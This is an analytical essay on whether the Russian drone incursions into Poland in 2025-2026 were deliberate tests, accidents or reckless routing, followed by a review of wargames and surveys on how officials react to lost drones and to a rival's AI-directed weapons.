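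The count of drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025 kept rising. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Poland downs multiple Russian drones after ‘huge number’ enter its airspace overnight* (2025) reported the military's first figure, "more than 10". Later that day, foreign minister Sikorski reported 19 breaches in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace* (2025). The figure soon rose to 21, and in November Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz put it at 23, according to UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat* (2025). By October 2026 investigators had found more than 30 drones in 27 places, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026).

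The counts differ partly because one drone can breach a border twice and, according to Klisz, some broke up in the air. The radar data were probably incomplete too. Ministers were judging Russia's purpose that morning from a figure that was too low by at least a third.

### What each government said

Sikorski said the Polish and NATO air forces had assessed that the drones "did not veer off course, but were deliberately targeted". President Trump said the incursion "could have been a mistake". Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it wasn't, adding, "And we know it." Kyiv Independent's *US not sure Russia deliberately launched drones into Poland, Rubio says* reports that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted more facts before deciding. NATO took no position on the motive, but its secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless and unacceptable whatever Russia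 had intended.

*Pro-Russian disinformation spreads false narrative about drone incursion in Poland* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland, and that the Kremlin accused Warsaw of spreading "myths". The chief of the Belarusian general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, blamed jamming by both Russia and Ukraine. He said his forces had shot down some stray drones and exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania.

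Most of these speakers had a reason to say what they said regardless of what had happened. Poland wanted more air defences from its allies, and a deliberate attack justifies those better than a navigation failure does. Trump had less need to respond if nobody had meant it, as was also true after Iran shot down the Global Hawk. Moscow would have denied planning a strike in either case.

Anonymous intelligence officials had less to gain, and they were divided. A week after the incursion, Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand reported for CNN, in *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland*, that American and other Western officials could not tell whether it was an accident or a probe. A senior US official put the odds at "50-50", and a senior Western official was "leaning" toward an accident. *Why Were There Russian Drones Over Poland?* (2025), an Antiwar.com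 article that argues for an accident, quotes the "50-50" passage.

### Numbers, range and launch sites

Michigan Public quoted Kurt Volker, a former US ambassador to NATO, as telling the radio programme Morning Edition that so many drones do not get so far into Poland unless Russia means them to. Justin Bronk of the London think tank RUSI made the argument more carefully in the BBC's *Accidental or deliberate?*, saying that earlier incursions had involved one drone or very few, which guidance malfunctions explained more easily.

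Bronk is right about separate malfunctions, but a single jammer can divert a whole group, so past incursions are more telling than the number of drones. Meduza's *Poland’s unwanted visitors* identifies the drones that crashed as Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia sends to overload Ukrainian air defences. Gerberas had already strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia, but never on this scale. The Republic's *NATO’s first battle with Russian drones inside its own borders* notes that Russia has mixed decoys into its attacks since 2024. If jamming can push a large group into Poland, it is odd that this had not happened before. Anyone who thinks it was an accident needs to explain what was different that night, such as a new route close to the border or a newly placed jammer.

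Russian officials implied that their drones could not reach Poland. David Bacci, an aerodynamics researcher at Oxford, told Nilsson-Julien that the usual range figure of about 600 km assumes a return journey. A Gerbera flying one way can cover about 1,200 km. Mariusz Cielma, who edits a Polish military technology monthly, said that removing the warhead and fitting extra fuel tanks extends the range further, according to Polskie Radio's *Experts debunk false claims about drones over Poland* (2025). The Russian denial therefore fails, but the drones' range shows only that they could have reached Poland.

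The launch sites might have been better evidence of intent. Tusk at first said that the drones had flown mainly from Belarus. Ukraine has no targets west of Belarus, so a westward launch from there would have been strong evidence that Russia sent the drone on purpose. But Rzeczpospolita reports that investigators later traced the launches to mobile platforms in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in occupied Ukraine, and that only a few drones crossed Belarus. Western Ukraine, which Russia was attacking that night, is about as far from those places as eastern Poland is, and a drone bound for Lviv would start in much the same direction as one bound for Lublin.

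### Lost, or following a route?

The senior US official who gave even odds also said that the flight pattern suggested the drones were lost and trying to regain a satellite signal. Khomenko's *What Were Russian “Gerbera” Drones Really Looking For in Poland?* reports that Defense Express, a Ukrainian outlet, saw the flight paths as deliberate, claiming that they followed major roads and radar stations towards Warsaw and Lublin.

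Poland has so many roads that most lines drawn west from the border will run near one for a while. A match between a drone's path and a road would be meaningful only if it were closer than chance would produce. A wandering path is better evidence that the flight was unplanned, because wandering uses fuel and achieves nothing, although a planner might include some turns to see which radars switched on.

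Experts also disagree about whether jamming could have taken the drones so far. One drone came down near Mniszków in central Poland, 300 km from the Belarusian border. Cielma argues that jamming would make a drone less accurate but would not send it hundreds of kilometres off course, since many drones of this family also use inertial navigation, which calculates position from the drone's own measured movements and needs no radio signal. Meduza considers the Gerbera more vulnerable because it probably has a basic satellite antenna. Jamming can drown out the signal to such an antenna, and spoofing can replace it with a false one. Russia's more expensive Geran attack drones have antennas with several elements, so a computer can compare what each receives and reject interference. *What were Russian drones doing in Poland?*, published by bne IntelliNews, quotes *The Bell* as finding that some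 Western experts did not rule out successful jamming of drones as simple as the Gerbera.

A jammer can send a drone far off course without affecting it the whole way. If a Gerbera loses its position over western Ukraine and has no good backup navigation, it may keep flying west until it runs out of fuel. Rzeczpospolita reports that drones did fall for that reason. The dispute therefore depends on how good the backup was. An error of 300 km is not surprising if the drone's inertial navigation was poor. If it was decent, a drone aimed at Lviv should have come down somewhere near Lviv, and its arrival in central Poland would need another explanation.

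### Empty drones as evidence

On 11 September, prosecutors in Lublin said that the drones they had examined so far contained no explosives, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025). Sikorski told the Guardian that the drones were "all duds", which suggested that Russia had "tried to test us without starting a war", according to Polskie Radio's summary of the interview (2025).

A tester could reasonably be expected to send empty drones, but an accident would also have scattered empty drones over Poland, because decoys usually carry nothing. The fact that most of the drones seem to have been Gerberas doesn't settle the question either. A tester would choose Gerberas because they are cheap, and jamming would be especially likely to divert them because their antennas are poor.

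Two months later, Klisz said that several of the drones had carried explosive charges, including some that people had taken for decoys. He was talking about how dangerous the night had been and drew no conclusion about Moscow's purpose. But his account contradicts the premise of Sikorski's argument, that all the drones were unarmed, which Sikorski had repeated in October in another Guardian interview reported by Polskie Radio (2025). Rzeczpospolita later reported that most of the drones were unarmed and that the loads of those the jets destroyed were still secret.

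An empty payload and an armed one shouldn't both count as proof that a drone was sent on purpose. If analysts would read an empty drone as a test and an armed one as an attack, the payload isn't evidence of intent. It does matter for safety, because a crew that recognises a decoy airframe can't assume it is harmless. Rzeczpospolita's *Przenosił materiały wybuchowe. Ładunek rosyjskiego drona wysadzono na plaży* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Polish military police blew up a working warhead from a newer model, the Gerbera 2, on a Baltic beach.

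Some of the drones carried SIM cards from Polish mobile operators. This looks more incriminating, because a drone meant only for Ukraine has no obvious need of a Polish network, and a cellular link can report a drone's position or send back what it detects. But there may be an innocent explanation, since foreign cards can roam on Ukrainian networks. According to Rzeczpospolita, Defense Express noted in September 2025 that modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards had been found in Russian equipment two months earlier. Russia may have been preparing early, or such cards may already have been standard in its equipment.

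### The warning from Minsk

Poland confirmed that Belarus had warned it that drones were coming. The warning is some evidence of an accident, since it would spoil a surprise test, but it is much better evidence that Belarus did not want the drones to do harm than it is of what Russia intended. Belarus is a separate government with its own reasons to stay out of a fight with NATO, and its officers may have known no more than Poland's about Russia's intentions. Only a few of the drones crossed Belarus, so Muraveiko could not explain the others.

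The Spectator's *Why is Putin probing Poland with drones?* (2025) gives two more arguments that the incursion was an accident. First, according to some reports, Russian bombers turned back without firing their missiles after the drones entered Poland, as if commanders had been alarmed. Second, a provocation would have been reckless just before Zapad-2025, a large exercise by Russia and Belarus. If the reports are true, the bombers' return is stronger evidence than the timing of the exercise, because a commander who had planned the incursion would have had less reason to change the plan partway through. Sikorski himself later called the incursion "tactically stupid", which is only weak evidence of an accident because governments sometimes do stupid things deliberately.

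The argument between "test" and "mistake" leaves out recklessness. A Western intelligence source quoted in Adnkronos' *Poland, US and other allied intelligence uncertain* (2025) thought that the Kremlin's tolerance for risk in choosing targets had changed. An officer could have sent decoys with poor navigation close to the Polish border, through heavy jamming, knowing that some would cross and not caring. The crossings would then be faults on a deliberately chosen route. Poland could fairly blame Russia for them without believing that anyone in Moscow had decided to test NATO that night. Recklessness also fits more of the evidence than a pure accident does, because a new and riskier route would explain why nothing on this scale had happened earlier.

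### What the Polish investigation found

Poland expected expert reports by 15 April 2026 on what had crossed the border, how many of the drones were armed and how much danger they posed, according to European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026). In March, Bejda (2026), a deputy defence minister, told parliament that the detailed analysis was classified. On 7 April, Myrcha (2026), the deputy justice minister, declined to give findings while the proceedings continued.

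Prosecutors closed the case in October because they could not identify who had ordered or directed the flights. Most of the file is secret or top secret, including the part on whether the incursion was a test or an accident. According to Rzeczpospolita's own information, investigators lean towards the view that it was a test, meant to check Polish procedures and to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles.

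These people had the wreckage, so their opinion deserves more weight than first-morning impressions. But it is only a leaning, it comes through unnamed sources, and they work for a state that announced its answer within hours. A route programmed into a drone with a destination in Poland would be far more persuasive, but Poland has not published one. On the public evidence, a deliberate test is somewhat more likely than an innocent accident, and reckless routing is a serious alternative to both. That is enough to justify stronger defences on the border, but not a strike on a Russian launch site.

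### Strays from a friendly country

Ukraine also launches drones at targets in north-western Russia, and in 2026 some of them strayed into the Baltic states. Ukraine depends on those states' support and has no motive to attack them, so these flights are about as close as observers can get to a sample made up only of accidents. They show that long-range drones can cross NATO borders without the side that launched them intending it. But observers can't use them to estimate how often Gerberas stray by accident, because Gerberas have different navigation equipment and meet different jammers.

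Jamming also complicates the idea of a fault. Suppose a Russian jammer sends a Ukrainian drone into Estonia. The drone's owner didn't intend this, but the jammer's crew may have been defending a refinery, or may have been glad to see the drone go west. So there could be hostile intent behind the flight, from someone other than the drone's owner.

The first difficulty is often finding out who owns the drone. On the night of 27 November 2026, a drone briefly crossed into Latvia from the east. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvia launched an interceptor drone, which returned without establishing where the intruder was from or whether anything had destroyed it. A few hours later, Estonia sounded alerts in six counties after the governor of Russia's neighbouring Leningrad region reported a Ukrainian drone attack. *‘A restless and difficult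 night’ in the Baltics* (Euronews, 2026) reports that earlier that month, radar operators were following four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons from Belarus while NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed.

People who misidentify the owner of a stray weapon usually misread the intent behind it too. When a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022, some early reports blamed Russia. The debris came from a Ukrainian air-defence missile fired at a Russian attack. Anyone who accepted those early reports would have asked why Russia hit Poland, when Russia had made no decision to do so.

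### The drone of 23 November 2026

Three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland on 20 November 2026. Three days later, at 22.50, a jet-powered Russian drone crossed the border near Dorohusk during another attack on western Ukraine. It flew about 20 km into Poland, turned in a loop before reaching the town of Chełm and left after eight or nine minutes, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosyjski dron latał nad Polską 9 minut. Dlaczego wojsko go nie zestrzeliło?* (2026).

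Paweł Zalewski, a deputy defence minister, said that Poland assumed the flight was intentional. NATO ambassadors had met that afternoon, and he found it hard to imagine that the timing was a coincidence. The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ambassadors were meeting about Russian missiles that had just come down in Poland. Russia was attacking next to the border again that night, so a stray soon after the meeting was not so unlikely. The drone's loop is better evidence, since a drone on a reconnaissance flight has to return, whereas a Gerbera that has lost its way tends to keep going until it crashes. But a drone that lost its satellite signal and then recovered it might also turn back. Cameras on the drone would help to distinguish a reconnaissance flight from a stray. Unnamed sources told the Polish Press Agency that it had cameras, but the military's spokesman would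 not confirm this, and Zalewski said he had no information on whether it was a reconnaissance drone.

The operational commander authorised a shootdown, but nobody fired, and the accounts of why differ a little. The spokesman told Rzeczpospolita that Polish jets were not flying because of the weather, so the permission applied to ground-based weapons, and that the drone left before anybody used them. The Operational Command said in a public statement, quoted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian drone breaches Polish airspace during attack on Ukraine* (2026), that commanders decided not to fire because of the risk of damage. Both may be true, since commanders have less reason to risk debris falling on a village when a drone is already leaving.

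A Russian analyst can misread Poland's response as easily as Poland can misread the drone. If the flight was a test, the analyst has to work out whether Poland was restrained, careful about civilians or too slow, and each answer supports a different next move. If it was an accident, the analyst may read about the authorisation in the newspapers and take it as a sign that Poland is ready to fire at lost aircraft.

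Although Zalewski said Russia had sent the drone on purpose, he warned in another interview that expelling the Russian ambassador would strain relations to the point of risking war, according to YAC News' *Russian drone crossed into Poland deliberately, Zalewski says* (2026). It is unusual for a minister to take both positions in the same week.

### India's missile, 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile flew 124 km into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Pakistani radar crews had only minutes to watch the supersonic missile. Pakistan did not fire back. Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to strike back with a similar missile but held off because an early assessment suggested that something was wrong.

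Several features of the launch suggested a fault rather than an attack. There was only one missile, nothing followed it, it struck nothing of military value, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Two days later, India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing, and that it deeply regretted this. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. India first blamed the equipment and then its own officers, but in both explanations nobody with authority had wanted to fire at Pakistan.

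Pakistan never fully accepted India's explanation. It complained that India had not warned it promptly, asked for a joint investigation, and rejected India's decision to close the matter. So the two governments did not need to agree on the cause to avoid a fight. Pakistan only had to think an attack unlikely enough to risk waiting, which was easier because the missile did so little damage. One case can't show that this would work after a hundred deaths, or while the two armies were already shooting at each other.

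India's behaviour also made its claim easier to believe. Admitting that it had lost control of a missile was embarrassing, and dismissing three officers was a real loss. A state that had fired on purpose could have accepted both, but it would have gained very little in return.

### Sending a drone and calling it lost

A drone sent across a border as a probe is much more useful if its owner can blame the navigation. The owner can learn how quickly the other side detects it, which radars come on and who has to give permission to fire. If the flight causes trouble, the owner can say that the drone strayed. Sydorenko (2025), writing for the Warsaw Institute, describes the September incursion as a controlled and ambiguous provocation of this kind. Justin Crump of the risk company Sibylline told the BBC that the drones' lack of warheads made it easier for Russia to play the incident down. The excuse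 can work without convincing Poland, as long as it leaves enough doubt for an American president to say "mistake" while a Polish prime minister says "attack". An alliance that disagrees about what happened will find it hard to agree on a reply.

The excuse that a drone strayed by accident is more believable when real accidents are common. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 drones a year cross a border by accident and their owner sends two more on purpose. Only one crossing in 11 is deliberate, so a neighbour who calls any given crossing an accident will usually be right. If better navigation cut the accidents to one a year, the same two deliberate crossings would make up two-thirds of the total. A state that finds the excuse useful therefore has a reason not to spend money on better antennas, besides the usual one of keeping decoys cheap.

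Russia gave conflicting explanations for the drones that entered Poland in 2025. Sydorenko reports that its defence ministry said they had strayed during strikes on Ukraine. *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (2025), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes other Russian messages that blamed Kyiv. One claimed that Ukraine had taken control of the drones, and another that it had jammed their satellite signal. Fabricated maps showed them taking off from Ukraine. These stories can't all be true, and a government reporting a real accident would have done better to pick one and release the planned routes. But Iran also denied shooting down the Ukrainian airliner in 2020, when an air-defence crew had done it by mistake, so a dishonest reply doesn't prove that an act was deliberate.

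Observers can also go wrong by ruling out Ukrainian jamming because Russian accounts promote it. Their conclusion then still depends on what Russia says, and propagandists will use a true explanation when it is convenient. PISM and Cielma both list Ukrainian jamming among the false stories that Russia was spreading, yet the senior US official who spoke to CNN thought it might well be what had happened.

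### Answering the violation, whatever the motive

Rutte's position doesn't depend on what Russia intended. Russian drones entered NATO airspace, and NATO could act on that without settling whether the odds that they were sent on purpose were 50-50. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, and within three days NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defence along its eastern flank.

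Poland has since applied the same idea to individual aircraft. On 17 September 2026 its operational commander authorised F-16 pilots in advance to shoot down a fast object if it crossed the border, according to Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026). The object came down four kilometres short of the border, near Yahodyn in Ukraine.

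There is a good case for shooting down any drone that crosses the border, whether or not it was sent on purpose. A pilot can see whether an aircraft is over the border but not why. Under this policy, claiming a fault doesn't save the drone, so its owner has less to gain from lying, and an owner who keeps losing drones has a reason to route them further away. A mistaken shot also kills nobody aboard.

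The policy is expensive, though. Bacci estimated that an air-to-air missile costs between $300,000 and $1 million, against about $10,000 for a Gerbera. General Wiesław Kukuła, chief of Poland's general staff, said he would use a missile costing a hundred times as much as its target if it saved even one life. That is reasonable for one night but less so for a campaign. Defense One's *Poland seeks better counter-drone tech after Russian incursion* (2025) reports that Sikorski himself told reporters jets and Patriot missiles were probably not the best tools against cheap drones. If the Polish investigators are right that Russia wanted NATO to use up missiles, then shooting at every drone partly serves that aim. The BBC also pointed out that Moscow would learn something useful from the response even if the incursion was an accident.

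Some of the missiles fired that night missed. One, from a Dutch F-35, hit a house in the village of Wyryki, and others landed on farmland and in a wood. Puzio's *Umorzone śledztwo w sprawie rosyjskich dronów. Prokuratura* (2026) reports that prosecutors concluded the military had acted lawfully. They also closed a separate inquiry into the house, according to Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). Reports around the world had already attributed the wrecked roof to a Russian drone, and UNITED24 Media was still doing so in November 2025. The damage looked like some of the best evidence that the drones were dangerous, but Poland's own side had caused it.

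Ignoring motives is also not enough once a government wants to do more than clear its airspace. Shooting down a lost drone is a tolerable mistake, but bombing the site that launched it is not. Before doing that, a government would need to know much more than whether the drone crossed the border, including whether it was sent on purpose.

When a pilot fires under a standing permission, the other side also has to work out what was intended. If the object near Yahodyn had flown another four kilometres and an F-16 had destroyed it, officials in Moscow would have had to decide whether the Polish government had chosen to confront Russia that day or a pilot had followed an order that covered anything crossing the border.

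## Experiments on how people respond to a rival's machines

If that F-16 had fired, officials in Moscow would also have had to decide how much a lost drone mattered. Researchers study decisions like this with wargames, in which players work through an invented crisis, and survey experiments, in which people read slightly different versions of a story and answer the same questions. Both methods let a researcher change one fact, such as whether an aircraft has a crew, and keep everything else the same.

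Real incidents rarely allow a clean comparison between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *Wargame of Drones*, by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), begins with two incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have responded differently because the jet had a crew. But a government can also keep quiet about a drone more easily than about a pilot, and a second shootdown within weeks may have suggested that Turkey had a policy of shooting down Russian aircraft.

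### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams to isolate the effect of the crew. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend to a senior commander how to respond. *Game of Drones* (2019), Lin-Greenberg's earlier account, reports that the games were held at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Labs in late 2017.

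In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia had a territorial dispute with an American ally. A Katunian missile had just brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a small crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

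| What the teams did or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Feared that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result on strikes is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes whatever kind of aircraft they had lost, the chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed games is 1 in 35. The games can't show how large the effect would be among real staffs, and Lin-Greenberg does not use them for that.

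The teams that lost a drone proposed protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border, and one threatened sanctions. Most worried that doing nothing would invite an attack on a crewed plane next time. But they also joked about the loss ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew, by contrast, said the gloves were off. Even so, Lin-Greenberg found that the teams talked more about preventing further attacks than about revenge.

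The restraint may not last if a state keeps losing drones. Lin-Greenberg expects the state to respond more forcefully once the losses weaken its operations, which would happen sooner if its fleet is small.

### Restraint without a judgement of intent

These games don't show that people see less hostility when a machine is involved. The lost machine belonged to the players' own side, and the rival's act was the same missile launch in every game. Lin-Greenberg searched the discussions for signs of anger, fear of escalation, concern about reputation and a wish to weaken the enemy, none of which is a judgement about whether Katunia's leaders had ordered the launch. A team could think the launch was deliberate and still recommend a protest because nobody had died.

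It would have been reasonable to ask who ordered the launch. In 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's authorisation, and the United States nearly struck air-defence sites there in response. Lin-Greenberg uses the case to show that a local act can widen a crisis. It also shows that a launch by a state's forces may reveal little about what its government wants.

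In a follow-up survey, Lin-Greenberg gave 158 American military officers a similar story and asked them to choose from five responses, ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. The story involved the loss of either a drone or a crewed aircraft, whose pilot died, was captured or got home safely. On average, officers wanted a stronger response to the loss of the crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived, which suggests that deaths alone don't explain the difference.

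So deaths can't be the whole explanation. Captivity is a serious harm, and even a rescued pilot has been in mortal danger. But officers might also be judging the attacker's intent. An officer might reasonably infer worse aims from an attack on a crewed plane than from one on a drone, because the attacker has shown a willingness to kill people and not just to destroy equipment. The survey recorded only the response that officers chose, so it can't separate this explanation from anger at the danger to the pilot.

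In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they thought retaliation was unlikely. This is another reason not to treat a shootdown as a sign that a government wants a war.

### The 2016 survey

In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put similar choices to a much larger group. Its report, *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, covers 259 Americans and 263 Indians recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. It also covers 656 people who knew more about military affairs, about half of whom had served in the armed forces. Everyone imagined that their country or a close ally was in an important territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

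Among the American public, 72% approved of shooting down a rival's drones in the disputed area, but only 45% approved of shooting down its crewed aircraft. Respondents also considered a scenario in which the rival had shot down one of their country's aircraft and the military wanted to shoot down the next plane the rival sent, with or without a crew. Approval was 23% if the lost aircraft was a drone and 64% if it had people aboard. About 130 people read each version, so the margin of error on these gaps is roughly 12 percentage points, and both gaps are too large to attribute to chance.

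Unlike most of these experiments, the question about the rival's drones concerns an enemy machine. But respondents read that the other country "deploys" drones into the territory, so they had no reason to wonder whether the drones had lost their way. The survey shows that 72% would shoot down a drone that somebody had sent, but not how many of them would have assumed that somebody sent it if the story had left this open.

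The more expert respondents answered the retaliation question much as the American public did. The Indian respondents, however, were considerably more willing than the Americans to retaliate over a drone, and whether the lost aircraft had a crew made no statistically significant difference to their answers. CNAS suggests that long experience of conflict with Pakistan over Kashmir may explain this. Some 263 people doing paid tasks online don't represent India's public, let alone its generals, but the result is a reason not to assume that a rival will be as restrained over a lost drone as Americans say they would be.

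Respondents who had served in the military were also more likely than others to approve of retaliation when a drone was lost, but no more likely when a crewed aircraft was lost. CNAS thinks that people with a military background are quicker to see the act itself as hostile, even if it kills nobody. This is the only part of the survey's analysis that touches on perceived intent, and it is a guess about people's reasons. The survey asked whether respondents approved of shooting down the next plane, and a veteran might approve for a different reason, such as wanting to deter the enemy from attacking useful drones.

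### Less forgiveness for a rival's AI

The Just Security essay reports research that contrasts with these studies, which suggest that machines might calm a crisis. According to the essay, national security experts may be more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, and the main motive for retaliation may be to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine".

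The relevant research is almost certainly Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's *Algorithms and Influence* (2022), which describes two survey experiments on American national security experts. In one, the experts considered an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. They thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. The abstract gives the direction of this difference but not its size or the number of experts, so it is hard to judge how much the difference would matter in a crisis.

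The experiment still adds to the drone studies because the machine belonged to the rival. Americans also died in both versions, which means the absence of deaths can't explain the result. The story described an accident, so the experts did not have to mistake a fault for an order to favour retaliation. A government could therefore judge correctly that nobody had intended an attack and still escalate because it objected to the rival using AI at all.

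Experts might feel this way because a flawed targeting program, unlike a tired operator, may repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions return, and retaliation could make the rival withdraw it. Or they may think that letting software decide whom to kill is so reckless that any resulting death deserves punishment, much as many people in the Iraq survey blamed the commander for harm that he foresaw and ignored.

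The rival would need to respond differently to each motive. If the experts mainly want to prevent another accident, the rival could calm them by switching the weapon off and letting inspectors confirm it. If they want to punish the decision to delegate, switching it off afterwards may look like an admission of guilt. The phrase Just Security quotes fits punishment better. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg write more generally in their abstract that experts are "less forgiving of errant AI systems than of similarly erring humans".

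In their other experiment, experts were less likely to take military action when their own side had used AI to analyse the intelligence than when people had analysed it. By contrast, experts were more punitive when a rival's AI weapon killed their troops. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, a summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, concludes that AI can change how decision-makers perceive their rivals. That is a plausible reading, but both reported results concern what experts would do, not what they thought the rival wanted.

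### Does a machine shield the person who delegates?

A non-military laboratory experiment found nearly the reverse. In *Hiding behind machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl let participants delegate a task that affected other people's pay, and then let people punish or reward one another. Participants who delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated to another person. If governments behaved the same way, a state could avoid blame by delegating harmful acts to software.

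The two results may both be right, because the stakes were so different. Few people object to letting a computer handle a small task for money, but many object to letting one decide who dies. With lethal weapons, the decision to delegate may itself seem wrong, which would increase the delegator's blame instead of reducing it. The studies also made different comparisons. In the laboratory, everyone being judged had delegated, either to a person or to a machine. The experts compared a weapon that used AI with one that people operated, and any blame fell on the same rival state in both cases.

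Research on civilian machines is just as mixed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews studies in which people put more blame on systems with greater autonomy than on systems that relied on human input. But it cites a study of bail decisions in which people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias towards blaming driverless cars.

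People may also get little satisfaction from punishing a machine. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people hold machines responsible for harm and punish them, but feel less strongly that justice has been done than when they punish a person. Nobody has tested this with weapons. If it carries over, many people would still want further punishment after the drone that killed a soldier was destroyed, and the obvious remaining targets would be the officers who launched it and their government.

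### Signalling with an autonomy setting

Most of these experiments asked people to react to a single event. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a conflict in which machines could act on their own. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used that choice to signal resolve and commitment. A player who gave a system more autonomy was in effect telling the other side that no person would be in a position to hesitate.

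This is the logic of Schelling's black box on a smaller scale. The finding covers what the senders meant by a setting, not what the other side understood. A real rival would have the same trouble checking the setting as it would checking Sacks's blockade vessels.

The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The two results could easily make each other worse. Suppose a navy puts its uncrewed boats on their most autonomous setting and announces this to show resolve. An hour later, one of the boats fires on a patrol vessel that came too close, before any officer has seen the contact. Nobody ordered the shot, but the announcement makes that harder for the rival to recognise, because the shot looks like the navy carrying out a threat.

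RAND drew two other lessons that are slightly at odds. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. The second lesson gives some reason to doubt Leys's fear that South Korea would trust America less if robots replaced American troops on the border. RAND calls the report exploratory, and its lessons come from one game, with no comparison game with slower machines. The game shows that players can escalate unintentionally this way, but not how often they would, or whether people under the same pressure would have done better.

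### Twenty-nine players and an unknown AI

CSIS has criticised predictions of AI-driven "flash wars" for relying on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games rather than tests. In early 2023 it ran two games designed as a controlled experiment. *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games, whose 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played as Green State, whose small ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons.

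CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups that differed only in the intelligence estimate they received of Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its national security system. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how it fitted into Purple's decisions. Most real governments are probably closer to the second group's position.

The crisis then got worse over three rounds. In the first, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in the allied state and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple widened its attacks to Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

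CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose in the first round or in how forceful those responses were. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

Twenty-nine people are too few to support the headline conclusion that the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Suppose that 30% of players would choose a harsh response when they understood the rival's AI and 60% when they didn't. With about 15 players in each group, a standard test would miss that important difference more than half the time.

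One significant difference appeared in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI recommended limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Players who didn't know favoured a more aggressive conventional response, arguing that it would stop the fighting sooner. CSIS describes the more aggressive response as an attempt to make up for poor intelligence with greater force, and suggests that states may even escalate to find out what a rival's systems can do.

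That result deserves as much caution as the others. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups. If AI made no difference to any of them, and each had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in four. The finding is a good reason to run a larger experiment on uncertainty about a rival's AI, but it isn't yet good evidence that such uncertainty makes people more aggressive.

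The CSIS and RAND findings do not really contradict each other. In RAND's game, the players' own machines acted at high speed. In CSIS's games, how much the players knew about Purple's AI varied, but no machine acted before its owners could stop it. A state might respond calmly to learning that its rival has a great deal of AI and still lose control once the systems start shooting.

The players' discussions bear more directly on intent than the statistics do. In the first round, the group that knew about Purple's AI accepted that Purple was trying to send a message but disagreed over whether it was being hostile. They talked about Purple's leaders as people seeking an advantage, with AI helping their staffs. They worried that Purple's automated warning systems might misread the group's surveillance flights as preparations for an attack. But they mostly took Purple's actions as the work of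 human beings who could be reached through diplomats.

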